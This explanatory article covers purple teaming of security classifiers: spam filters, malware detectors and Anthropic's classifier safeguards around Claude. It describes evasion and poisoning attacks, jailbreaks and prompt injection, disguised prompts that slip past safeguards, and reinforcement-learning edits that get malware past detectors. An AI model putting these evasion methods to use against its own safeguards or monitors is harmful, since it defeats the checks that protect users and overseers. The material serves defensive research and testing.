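# Purple-team development of security classifiers: attacking your own detector before release

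## What a security classifier does and what it means to attack one

A security classifier, or detector, is a learned model that decides whether an input, such as a program file, an email, or a chatbot prompt, is malicious. Malware classifiers and spam filters are the oldest examples. The newest are the safeguards that AI companies place around large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to block requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Both groups turn an input into a score and act on that score, and both are used against people who want a low score.

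Attackers adapt to the classifiers meant to stop them. Spammers learned early to misspell the words that filters looked for and to pad their messages with harmless words. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against learned models, describes how spammers moved their text into images in 2005, then covered the images with noise after filter makers began extracting the text. Developers can find some of these tricks before their customers do by attacking their own detector before release, and they use the results to repair it. This is called purple teaming, after security exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends.

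### From an input to a decision

A learning algorithm works on numbers, so a detector needs a fixed way to turn each input into a list of numbers, called its features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public method for malware that turns a Windows program into 2,568 features. Some are simple, such as the file's size. Others record how often each byte value occurs, whether any of 76 telltale text patterns appears, details of the digital signature, and which errors and warnings a standard parser produces when it reads the file.

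The researchers then trained a model on about 2.6 million labelled files. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did on a scan at least a month after it first appeared. The model has several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the file's features and outputs a small number, and the sum of these numbers gives the file's score.

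Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so neither rate means much without the other. At a 1% false positive rate, Joyce and colleagues' detector caught 94.48% of the malicious files in a test set from the weeks after the training data ended.

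*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses φ for the function that maps an object z to its features x = φ(z), and h for the function that gives the score h(x). With a threshold t, the detector tests whether h(φ(z)) exceeds t.

Safeguards around language models follow the same steps with different features. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the detectors that Anthropic built around its Claude models. Some are smaller language models retrained to judge a conversation. Others are linear probes, which reuse numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Nobody lists these features by hand, which makes it harder to say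 what the detector is responding to.

### The base rate and the cautious threshold

When malicious files are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most of a detector's alarms false. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, using a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 900 of the malicious files and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in twelve is correct.

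The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If p is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are malicious, then

share of alarms that are correct = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

When p is 0.001, the classifier flags far more harmless files than malicious ones unless its false positive rate is also tiny. The table applies the formula to the same million files at four invented settings.

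| True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Malicious files missed | Share of alarms correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 0 | 9% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 300 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 500 | 83% |

Catching every malicious file hardly changes the last column, but cutting false positives changes it a great deal, even when the detector misses hundreds more malicious files as a result.

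In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about systems that watch computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he thought no one would care about the alarms anymore. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) still put most machine-learning detectors at around 1 false alarm per 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions at 1 per 1,000.

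Developers therefore tend to fix the false positive rate first and accept whatever true positive rate results. According to Joyce and colleagues, many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier generation of Anthropic's safeguards, for which Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under set limits. That system refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the figure to 0.05% on real traffic.

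Such figures hold only for the model and data they were measured on. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a threshold meant to keep one model's false positives below 0.1%, but applies it to a later model without re-measuring the rate, which may be higher.

Some researchers instead prioritize catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) argues that extra false alarms, with analysts to sift them, are better than missed attacks, even though its detector produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) criticizes the race to reduce false alarms because a missed attack can do vastly more damage than wasting an analyst's time. False alarms matter more when a flag blocks a customer's program or refuses a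 user's question than when it only triggers a closer look. In one of Anthropic's two-stage systems, a light first detector sends roughly 10% of all traffic to a slower, more accurate second one, a rate that would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal.

The base-rate arithmetic also leaves out that an attacker can change a file and try again. It assumes a fixed population of malicious files, of which the detector catches a fixed share. Raising the threshold to spare customers false alarms makes evasion easier. If a malicious file scores 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small change may be enough to bring it under a threshold of 0.95, but its score would have to fall much further to get under a threshold of 0.5.

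Some real malware already evades detection. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, and tested their own detector on them. Its score on a measure that combines the share of correct alarms with the share of malicious files caught, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test files to 0.572. The base rate again explains part of that drop, since the researchers mixed these few files with 303,000 harmless ones. But rarity cannot explain all of it, because the detector scored 0.899 on a smaller set of 2,709 files from malware families new to it, mixed with the same harmless files.

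### Kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input so that a trained detector lets it through but it still does harm. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US standards institute NIST, makes this distinction. Teams that attack their own detector before release deal mostly with evasion, but a detector that keeps learning from user submissions is also exposed to poisoning, because some of those submissions will come from attackers.

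A prompt that gets past a language model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, they see the model's parameters and can often compute which changes would lower the score fastest. With black-box access, they see only its answers to their queries. Grey-box access falls in between. Biggio and Roli point out that black-box attackers still know what the detector is for, which gives them an idea of its training data and of the changes that might matter. They can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try those on the real one. A developer has white-box access to its own detector from the start. In *Dos and Don'ts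 of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend testing with white-box access where possible, on the old principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

A static attack is one the tester fixes in advance, such as a collection of known malicious prompts to run against each new version of a safeguard. It takes little effort and is repeatable, so it suits comparisons, and Cunningham and colleagues used static data to compare probe designs. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or revises against the particular defence under test. Cunningham and colleagues drew on more than 1,700 hours of such work by human attackers. A detector can do well on a static collection and still fail quickly against a person who studies it. Arp and colleagues argue that most evaluations must assume an adaptive adversary. They reviewed 30 prominent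 security papers and found that more than half made at least partly inadequate assumptions about attackers.

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, which depends on whether they count attempts or files. If an attacker makes 100 variants of each of ten malicious files, and one variant of each gets through, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per file.

### Numbers and working files

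Much research on evasion takes place in feature space, using the numbers that the model receives as input. An attack there consists of finding a change δ to a sample's features x such that the score of x + δ falls below the threshold. The result is a list of numbers, which can't infect a computer. A real attacker works in problem space, with actual files and messages, and needs a file whose features are close to x + δ.

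For software, there is usually no formula for turning features back into a file. The features used by Joyce and colleagues, for example, include both the byte counts and the file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. Entropy is determined by the byte counts, so an attack that changes only one of the two produces features that no file can have. Even when a matching file can exist, it may not work, as *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) stresses for Android apps.

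Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions for an attack in problem space. The attacker must have the means to change the program, and the program must still behave as before. The change must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs, and the result should look plausible to a person who inspects it. Inserting code also shifts features that the attacker did not mean to change. These conditions make evasion harder but still possible. Working with a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, the researchers automatically produced apps that evaded a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

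A disguised prompt is already text, so the attacker has no features to translate back, but the prompt must still draw a useful answer from the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A disguise that gets past a detector can therefore make the model much less useful to the attacker. The difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

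### Red, blue and purple teams

Computer security took its team colours from wargames, in which red played the enemy and blue played one's own side (StrategyPage, *Murphy's Law*, 2015). NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, a blue team as the group that defends the organisation, and a white team as the neutral referee.

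Some exercises depend on secrecy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, calls for covert tests because staff who expect an attack are more alert. Afterwards, the testers and the blue team replay the attack and carry out a purple-team exercise, which the regulation describes as collaborative testing by both groups. During the attack itself, purple teaming is used only as a last resort, when the test could not otherwise continue.

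Purple teaming is more an activity than a standing group. TechTarget's *Red vs. blue vs. purple team* describes a purple team as a mix of red and blue team members. Miessler argues in *The Difference Between Red, Blue, and Purple Teams* that an organisation whose red and blue teams work well together should not need a purple one.

For a detector, the blue side trains the model and sets its threshold. The red side gives the blue side the inputs that got through, which it can use for adversarial training, meaning retraining the model on attacks that succeeded against it or an earlier version. This speeds up repair, but the model's results on those attacks are then weak evidence of how well it detects others. Arp and colleagues treat the use of test data before the final evaluation as one form of "data snooping", and found at least partial snooping of some kind in 73% of the papers they reviewed.

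Who attacks the detector also matters. In first-party testing the developer attacks its own detector, in second-party testing someone the developer hires does it, and in third-party testing the attacker is independent of the developer. Real arrangements can combine features of these types. The EU rules let financial firms use their own staff for some tests, require external testers for every third test, and count a mixed team as internal. The external testers are still second-party by the definition above, because the firm being tested hires them, though a public authority has to validate the choice.

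## The developers' case: simulate the attacker before release

The case for attacking one's own detector starts from a complaint about cross-validation, the usual way to estimate how well a learned model will perform. The developer splits the labelled data into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served once as the test. The average of the five results is a good estimate as long as future inputs resemble the collected ones, a condition statisticians call the stationarity assumption.

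Cross-validation assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) argues that an adversary makes this assumption false. For example, if the word "meeting" seldom appears in spam, a filter trained on last year's mail will treat it as a sign of a harmless message. This will work in cross-validation, because every test part also comes from last year's mail, but spammers can then start adding "meeting" to their messages. Reshuffling the old mail can't show the designer how the filter will handle the new spam. To find out before spammers send it, the designer has to create it.

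### Two arms races

Biggio, Fumera and Roli distinguish a reactive arms race from a proactive one. In the reactive race, the adversary studies a filter already in use and finds a way around it. The designer then retrains the filter on the messages that got through and perhaps adds new features. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap". Users receive the spam until the filter is retrained to treat "che4p" as a spam word, and then the spammer picks another spelling.

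In the proactive race, the designer acts as both attacker and defender before release. They work out which attacks matter most, simulate them, measure the damage, add countermeasures where the damage is serious, and then attack the new version. The reactive race still begins once the detector is in use, but each round should take longer because the attacker needs more time, skill and money to find a weakness the designer missed. The detector should then stay useful for longer with less human attention.

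This argument is about cost, and Microsoft's AI red team makes it about AI products in general. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write that practical security aims to push the cost of a successful attack well above what the attacker would gain. The argument suits spam because spammers depend on sending huge volumes cheaply. When they moved their text into images, the messages took longer to make and more bandwidth to send, and imitating legitimate pictures more closely would have made the files larger still. Image spam did decline, although Biggio, Corona and colleagues call the cause debatable. The argument is probably weaker for an attacker who wants to get one malicious file into one valuable network and can afford to pay for it.

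Neither of the two 2014 works measured how much delay self-attack produces. Biggio, Corona and colleagues mention in a footnote that, in certain abstract models, a defender who only reacts but keeps learning from each attack can compete with one who plans ahead. So the advantage of anticipating attacks is plausible for most detectors, but theory does not guarantee it.

### A model of the attacker

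The instruction to simulate "the attacker" is too vague to serve as a test, because the designer could always imagine a weak one. Biggio and colleagues therefore ask the designer to write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and to derive the attack from these.

The attacker's goal may be to get malicious inputs through, to make the detector flag so many harmless inputs that people can't use the service, or to extract confidential information from the detector. The attacker may care about one particular message or any message. The designer expresses the goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through.

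An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and feedback from the deployed detector. Designers often assume that the attacker knows all of this. The assumption may be too pessimistic, but it gives a lower bound on the detector's performance, because an attacker with the same powers and less information can do no better.

Capability covers what the attacker can change. The designer must specify whether the attacker can poison the training data or only evade detection, how many inputs the attacker controls, and which features can change and by how much. Capability also includes the limits on working files described in the previous section.

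Once those three are fixed, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem, and the result depends on exactly what the attacker is trying to achieve. If the simulated attacker stops as soon as a message scores just below the threshold, the designer can defeat the attack by making the threshold slightly stricter. This causes some false alarms, and the designer learns little from the exercise. Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead assume an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible.

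The designer then mixes the simulated attacks into the test data. If q is the share of malicious inputs that attackers have altered, then malicious inputs follow the distribution

p(x | malicious) = q × p(x | malicious, altered) + (1 − q) × p(x | malicious, unaltered)

and the detection rate is the same weighted average of the rates on altered and unaltered inputs. Cross-validation on old data amounts to setting q to 0. Nobody knows the true q in advance, or which alterations attackers will choose, so the result is a what-if analysis and not a forecast.

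Company red teams still begin in much this way. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's AI red team opens an exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that real attacks on AI systems have so far been rare, so the team has few past breaches to copy and has to work from research and threat intelligence.

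### A what-if test on a linear filter

A small invented spam filter shows how the test works. The filter looks for four words and adds up the weights of those it finds: "prize" (+2.0), "transfer" (+1.5), "meeting" (−0.8) and "agenda" (−0.7). It flags any message that scores above 2.5. The spam message "Prize transfer" scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5, so the filter flags it.

The designer now plays a spammer who knows the weights and may add harmless words but not change the existing ones. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.7, still above the threshold. Adding "agenda" as well lowers it to 2.0, and the message passes with its prize offer intact.

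The result depends heavily on what the spammer is assumed to be able to do. If the spammer can also misspell words, changing only "prize" to "pr1ze" is enough to evade the filter. The filter does not recognise "pr1ze", so the message loses 2.0 points and scores 1.5.

Testing one message shows only that an attack exists. To learn how fast the filter fails, the designer repeats the attack on many messages and counts how many the filter still catches after each additional change. Suppose a version of the filter with a longer word list gives ten spam messages scores of 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.6, 3.9, 4.1, 4.4 and 5.0. None of the messages contains "meeting" or "agenda", and the spammer can add only those two words.

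| Harmless words added | Drop in each score | Messages still flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 of 10 |

Plotting these numbers gives a curve of detection against attacker effort. Ordinary testing measures only the first point on that curve. If 40% of spammers added both words and the rest added none, the filter would catch 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 100% = 72% of the spam.

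Biggio and colleagues did this with real email. They took 20,000 messages from a public collection in order of arrival, trained filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000. Their features recorded whether each word in a list was present (1) or absent (0), and their simulated spammer knew every weight and could insert or disguise up to n words per message. If the feature for word i is xᵢ before the attack and xᵢ′ after it, and its weight is wᵢ, the spammer's problem is to

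minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ′, subject to Σ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ n

The second sum counts the changed words. Each word adds to the score independently, so the spammer can find the best attack without an elaborate search. The spammer goes through the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, inserting harmless words that are missing and disguising spam words that are present, and stops after n changes. The researchers could make these changes directly to the lists of ones and zeros, since putting a word into an email is easy. Modifying malware takes far more care, for the reasons given in the previous section.

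They compared eight filters, built with two learning methods and word lists of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They scored each filter by its true positive rate accumulated over false positive rates from 0 to 10%. Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well, so a designer who relied on ordinary testing could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance declined at very different speeds. The filter that combined logistic regression, a standard linear method, with the 20,000-word list stayed clearly ahead of the others however many words the spammer changed.

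All of the spam still got through every filter after 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter. A real spammer without access to the weights would presumably need more changes. Even so, the comparison gave the designer a reason to choose one filter over seven others that had looked just as good, without giving up any ordinary accuracy.

In a second example, Biggio and colleagues tested a login system that checks both face and fingerprint by simulating impostors who could perfectly copy one of the two. At a setting where the system should have accepted 0.1% of impostors, it accepted 10% of those with a copied face and about 70% of those with a copied fingerprint. These results contradicted the common belief that such a system must be harder to fool than one that checks only face or fingerprint, because an impostor would have to fake both. The researchers acknowledge that perfect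 copies may be too pessimistic an assumption, but a designer would want to know about this weakness before installing the system.

In their third example, on poisoning, they trained a detector of unusual network traffic with two different settings. One setting did slightly better in ordinary tests but did worse than the other once about 1% of the training traffic came from the attacker. The other setting's performance barely changed until attack traffic exceeded 30% of the training data. In this case, the designer has to give up a little ordinary accuracy to make the detector much more resistant to poisoning.

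### The insider's advantages

Outsiders could run some of these tests too, but developers argue that they are better placed to do so. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) contains an early statement of their reasons. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one language model to write questions that might provoke a chatbot into offensive replies, and a classifier to detect those replies. Their target was a chatbot, not a detector, but the four advantages they listed for an internal red team apply to both.

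An internal team can make as many attempts as its computers allow. Companies usually limit how often an outside customer can query a model, partly to stop people from copying it. Perez and colleagues asked a model 500,000 generated questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, an outsider would need more than 16 months to ask the same questions.

Insiders also have full access to the model and its training data. In the spam example, the designer can see directly that "meeting" is the most useful word to add, whereas an outsider would have to try words and watch what happens. Access to the data also helps insiders recognise when an attack has succeeded. Perez and colleagues found that 1,709 of the chatbot's replies contained a run of 13 words that also occurred in its training data. An attacker without the data often could not tell a leaked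 passage from an invented one.

A third advantage is that insiders know private details about the system, such as what kinds of data it was trained on, and can aim their tests accordingly. Perez and colleagues warned against relying on this advantage, because an outsider can practise attacks on a substitute model.

The fourth advantage, which they considered perhaps the most important, is that insiders can act first and fix both the failures they find and the causes. For example, one offensive joke the chatbot told appeared 546 times in its training data, so developers could remove it before training the next version. Similarly, a malware team that traces a missed file to a mislabelled group of training examples can correct the labels instead of blocking that one file, while an outsider can only report the file.

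Fabian (2026), the head of Google's red teams, makes a more recent version of the argument in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*. He names two advantages that defenders hold: they know their own environment, and they can turn any tool attackers might use on themselves first. He is writing about company networks, where attackers have begun to use AI agents. He also expects freely downloadable models to match the hacking abilities of today's leading models within 6 to 12 months, so a head start with better tools may not last long. He considers secrecy about a system's design largely useless now, because AI agents can read documentation so quickly. This makes the third of Perez and colleagues' advantages weaker than it was in 2022. The freedom to test without limits and to fix the model before release does not depend on secrecy in the same way.

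Perez and colleagues also described the advantages outsiders have. An attacker needs only one success, while the defender has to stop every attack. Outsiders may find kinds of harm that the internal team never thought to test for, and they can reuse attacks that worked on other models.

### Who does the work

These advantages help little unless someone has the job of using them. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) adapts a computer security scheme that separates building, attacking and defending. It splits what the previous section called the blue side into a yellow team, which builds the model, and a blue team, which designs defences. Three mixed teams carry knowledge between the builders, attackers and defenders.

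| Team | Job |
| --- | --- |
| Yellow | Trains, builds and deploys the model |
| Red | Attacks it and lists the attacks that work |
| Blue | Proposes defences for the builders to put in place |
| Orange | Teaches builders how attackers work and sets up safer development practices |
| Purple | Turns the red team's successful attacks into defence strategies, together with red and blue |
| Green | Builds those defences into the model and its data |

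In this scheme, the purple team also prepares a standard set of attacks for the developers to test each model against. If the fix for a successful attack would push the model below its performance targets, the team records the attack as an open risk, and a review board considers it before release. For a malware detector, this could happen when the only known fix raises the false positive rate above what customers will accept. The record makes it harder for the company to forget a weakness it has accepted.

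People can belong to more than one team, and in a small organisation one person might be the whole orange team. Kalin and colleagues propose the scheme but report no trial of it. They warn that making a model more robust can take considerably more computing and staff time, and that there is usually a trade-off between defence and performance.

Large companies organise this work differently. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mainly to look for conventional security flaws and evasion attacks on older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had examined more than 100 generative AI products. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. NVIDIA's AI red team, part of its information security organisation, includes both security specialists and data scientists, and its job is to help reduce risks as well as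 find them. DeepMind has had a combined red and blue team called ReBl, which Brunner, Fabian and colleagues mention in *AI red teaming tradecraft*.

Google's dedicated AI red team keeps a detailed log of everything it does in an exercise. During the exercise, the log helps the blue team tell the red team's activity from a real attack. Afterwards, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the two teams compare the log with what the blue team detected and missed. This comparison may be the most useful part of the exercise for a detector, since a list of attacks that worked doesn't show how many others the detector caught.

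Smaller vendors describe similar work. Abnormal, an email security company, says in *We Attack Our Own Models First* (2026) that its engineers spend weeks trying to defeat a detection model before it ships. One of their methods is to generate attacks tuned to score just under the detection threshold. The company gives no figures on what the engineers found or how the models changed, so this is evidence only of what the company says it does.

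Many definitions of AI red teaming include working closely with developers. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), described it as structured testing for flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on red teaming of generative AI or close to it. In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and recommended the fixes, which amounts to purple teaming even if they don't call it that. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the faults that its training suggests, and become less creative as a result. This suggests that inside knowledge, the second and third advantages on Perez and colleagues' list, can narrow a search as well as speed it up.

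The fourth advantage, time to fix the cause, can also shrink. Eleven of the interviewees described testing that started only after the software was built, and four described testing just before public release. A deep flaw found at that stage threatens the launch date. One red teamer recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the blue team ought to win. Red teams were also small. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. A sample of 17 people, recruited partly through personal contacts, cannot show how common these problems are. Most of the interviewees also tested chatbots and image generators for harmful output, not malware detectors. But the developers' case assumes that a company wants to hear bad news early, and Ren and colleagues interviewed some people whose companies did not.

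### Finding a weakness and removing it

Developers can argue for attacking their own classifier before release without claiming that this will find every weakness. Biggio, Corona and colleagues say that the proactive approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. Perez and colleagues present their method as one way to uncover many failures, not as an exhaustive search. A what-if test measures how the classifier performs against the attacker the designer described, using the data the designer had.

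Developers who find a successful attack still have to work out how to fix the classifier. Biggio and colleagues left the design of secure classifiers open as a separate problem. They suggested choosing features that are harder to manipulate, or adding simulated attacks to the training data, and had encouraging early results with the latter. Experiments are needed to determine whether such retraining stops attacks other than the ones simulated, and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

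Repairs can also create new weaknesses, so Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single round of red teaming, and they expect the work never to be finished. They suggest that purple teaming, in which attack and defence go on continually, may do more to make attacks harder.

The remaining claim is that a designer who has run the attacks can choose between models that ordinary tests rank as equal, and knows roughly how much effort an attacker would need to defeat the chosen one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues add that the exercise forces the designer to decide consciously whether the detector is fit to release. A designer who learns that changing 40 words defeats the best available spam filter may have no better filter to use, but can still add a second line of defence behind it.

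## How a developer attacks and retrains a malware classifier

Attacking a malware classifier takes more preparation than attacking the spam filters in the previous section. The developer needs edits that leave a program working, a way to search through combinations of them, and a way to check the results. The work forms a loop:

1. Freeze a candidate detector, including its threshold.
2. Decide which changes the simulated attacker may make to a file, and how many.
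3. Search for altered files that the detector passes.
4. Run those files to confirm that they still do harm.
5. Work out why the detector passed them.
6. Repair the detector, usually by retraining it.
7. Attack the repaired detector afresh.
8. Test it on attacks kept out of training, and decide whether to release it.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues at the security company Endgame and the University of Virginia carried out most of this loop in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They built an automatic attacker for Windows malware classifiers, retrained a classifier on the files that evaded detection, and published their code with a frank list of what had gone wrong.

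### The frozen detector and the permitted changes

The developer freezes the candidate classifier before attacking it, because an evasion that works against one version may fail against the next. Anderson and colleagues trained their classifier, a set of decision trees, on 100,000 files. They set its threshold at 0.9, where it caught about 90% of malware with a false positive rate of roughly 1%. The same attack would probably have succeeded more often against a commercial detector, whose threshold would be higher.

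Their simulated attacker could choose from about ten kinds of edit that should not affect what a program does. These included renaming the file's internal sections, adding material the program never uses, removing its digital signature and compressing it. The attacker could make at most ten changes to any one file and 50,000 in total during training. The researchers set the limit of ten for two reasons. After a long series of changes, it is hard to determine during training which ones led to success. Repeating the same edit many times may also get a file past the detector, but the repetition is easy to recognise.

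The choice of permitted changes can matter as much as the attacker's skill. In *REPLICANT*, a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier papers often introduced new changes together with a new strategy for choosing among them, so readers could not tell which had made the attack stronger. McFadden and colleagues gave all their attackers the same changes, which transplanted pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones.

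### Searching for evasions

Anderson and colleagues searched for changes that evade the detector using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each round starts with a malicious file. The attacking program receives a list of 2,350 numbers that summarise the file and picks one of the permitted changes. The detector then scans the altered file. If the detector doesn't flag it, the attacking program receives a reward of 10 and the round ends. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the program tries another change, up to a limit of ten per round.

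Over many rounds, the attacker learns which change is most likely to lead to evasion in a given state, even if the reward comes several changes later. It receives only the detector's verdict, not its score. The researchers still expected their results to somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because its summary of each file included the kinds of features the detector used.

They trained four attackers, each on a different collection of malware, and tested each one on 200 files held back from its collection. They ignored any file that the detector missed before the attacker changed it. For comparison, they also picked changes at random from the list the attackers used.

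| Malware collection | Evasive files found in training | Evasion rate, trained attacker | Evasion rate, random changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed malware | 2,085 | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 1,543 | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 619 | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 2,444 | 19% | 18% |

On ransomware, the trained attacker got about six more files out of 200 past the classifier than random changes did. Most of the evasions came from the edits themselves, and learning added little beyond usually reducing slightly the number of edits needed. Without the last column, a reader might have credited the whole 12% to reinforcement learning.

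In later work, McFadden and colleagues trained an attacker on one detector and tested it against a target detector, across 1,764 such pairings. The attacker evaded the target with 78.8% of malicious apps, within twenty queries each. Choosing edits at random worked for 59.4%, about as many as two published attacks that the researchers ran under the same conditions. The random result is useful to a developer because, if random edits often work, attackers won't need much skill to find the weakness.

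### Checking that the files still work

The researchers at Endgame and Virginia chose edits that should have left every program working, but when they ran ten evasive files from the mixed collection in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), only eight worked properly. One likely reason is that some malware writers deliberately break the rules of the Windows file format. Windows runs their files anyway, but an editing library designed for files that follow the rules can damage them.

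Ten files are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and the true rate may have been even higher. *MERLIN* (Quertier, Marais and colleagues, 2022) cites a later team that found that more than 60% of the files altered with Anderson and colleagues' published tool were corrupted. If the same share applied to the roughly 24 ransomware files that evaded the detector, fewer than ten would have been working malware.

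Broken files distort both the attack results and the retraining. When the detector passes a program that can't run, this counts as a miss even though the program is harmless, so the detector looks weaker than it is. The broken files then enter the training data as examples of malware, and the detector may learn signs of damage that no real attacker's file would show.

Quertier and colleagues, at the telecoms company Orange, checked their edited files more thoroughly. During training, they counted an attempt as a failure if the edit broke the file. When an edited file evaded the detector, they ran it and the original in sandboxes (isolated systems for running suspect programs) and compared the requests each made to the operating system.

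Such checks take time, so researchers are tempted to rely on edits that should be safe. McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each transplanted piece of code would change an app's features, then ran their experiments on the features, which let them make 379,680 attack evaluations. Adding code is probably safer than rebuilding a Windows file, but they still relied on the design of the edits to keep the malware working. Relying on design had failed for two of Anderson and colleagues' ten files.

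### Finding the cause

A developer can't tell from evasive files alone what to repair, because an attacker may have made eight changes to a file when one would have been enough. *MAB-Malware*, a later attack tool, removes the changes that a successful evasion did not need, as *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (2021) explains. The remaining changes are better clues to the classifier's weakness.

Quertier and colleagues collect such clues in a "vulnerability report". For each evasion, their system records the sequence of changes, the detector's responses and exactly what the attacker added, such as a library name or a piece of text from a harmless program. Against Ember, a public malware classifier, one of their attackers came to rely on a single kind of change, inserting text from harmless programs. This attacker evaded Ember with 67% of the test files, compared with 25% for random changes.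 An analyst who read this in a report would know to look at how Ember treats text.

A report of this kind can also mislead when the detector returns only a verdict. Quertier and colleagues attacked a commercial antivirus product that worked this way, so the last change before an evasion received all the credit, even if earlier changes had contributed more. The attacker that had done well against Ember settled on one change that often came last. It evaded the product with 30% of 50 test files, while random changes succeeded with 50%. A second attacker, which learned whole sequences of changes, reached 70%. Developers who test their own model can avoid this problem by reading its score after every change.

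Developers can also attack one group of features at a time. Kaspersky, the antivirus company, did this with a neural network similar to the one in its product. It had trained the network on about 300 million files and set the threshold to allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless files, at which the network caught about 60% of malware. With full access to the network, Kaspersky's researchers could make it miss about 89% of the malicious files it had previously caught. They could reach 80% by changing only the features that record text, or 73% by changing only the statistics of added file sections. Fixing either weakness alone would therefore have left most of these evasions possible.

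The researchers then tested whether one standard addition could disguise any malicious file. They averaged the additions that had worked and applied the result to other files, but it removed only 17% of detections. The test was useful because a single addition that worked on every file would have been easy for attackers to share and fairly easy for Kaspersky to block.

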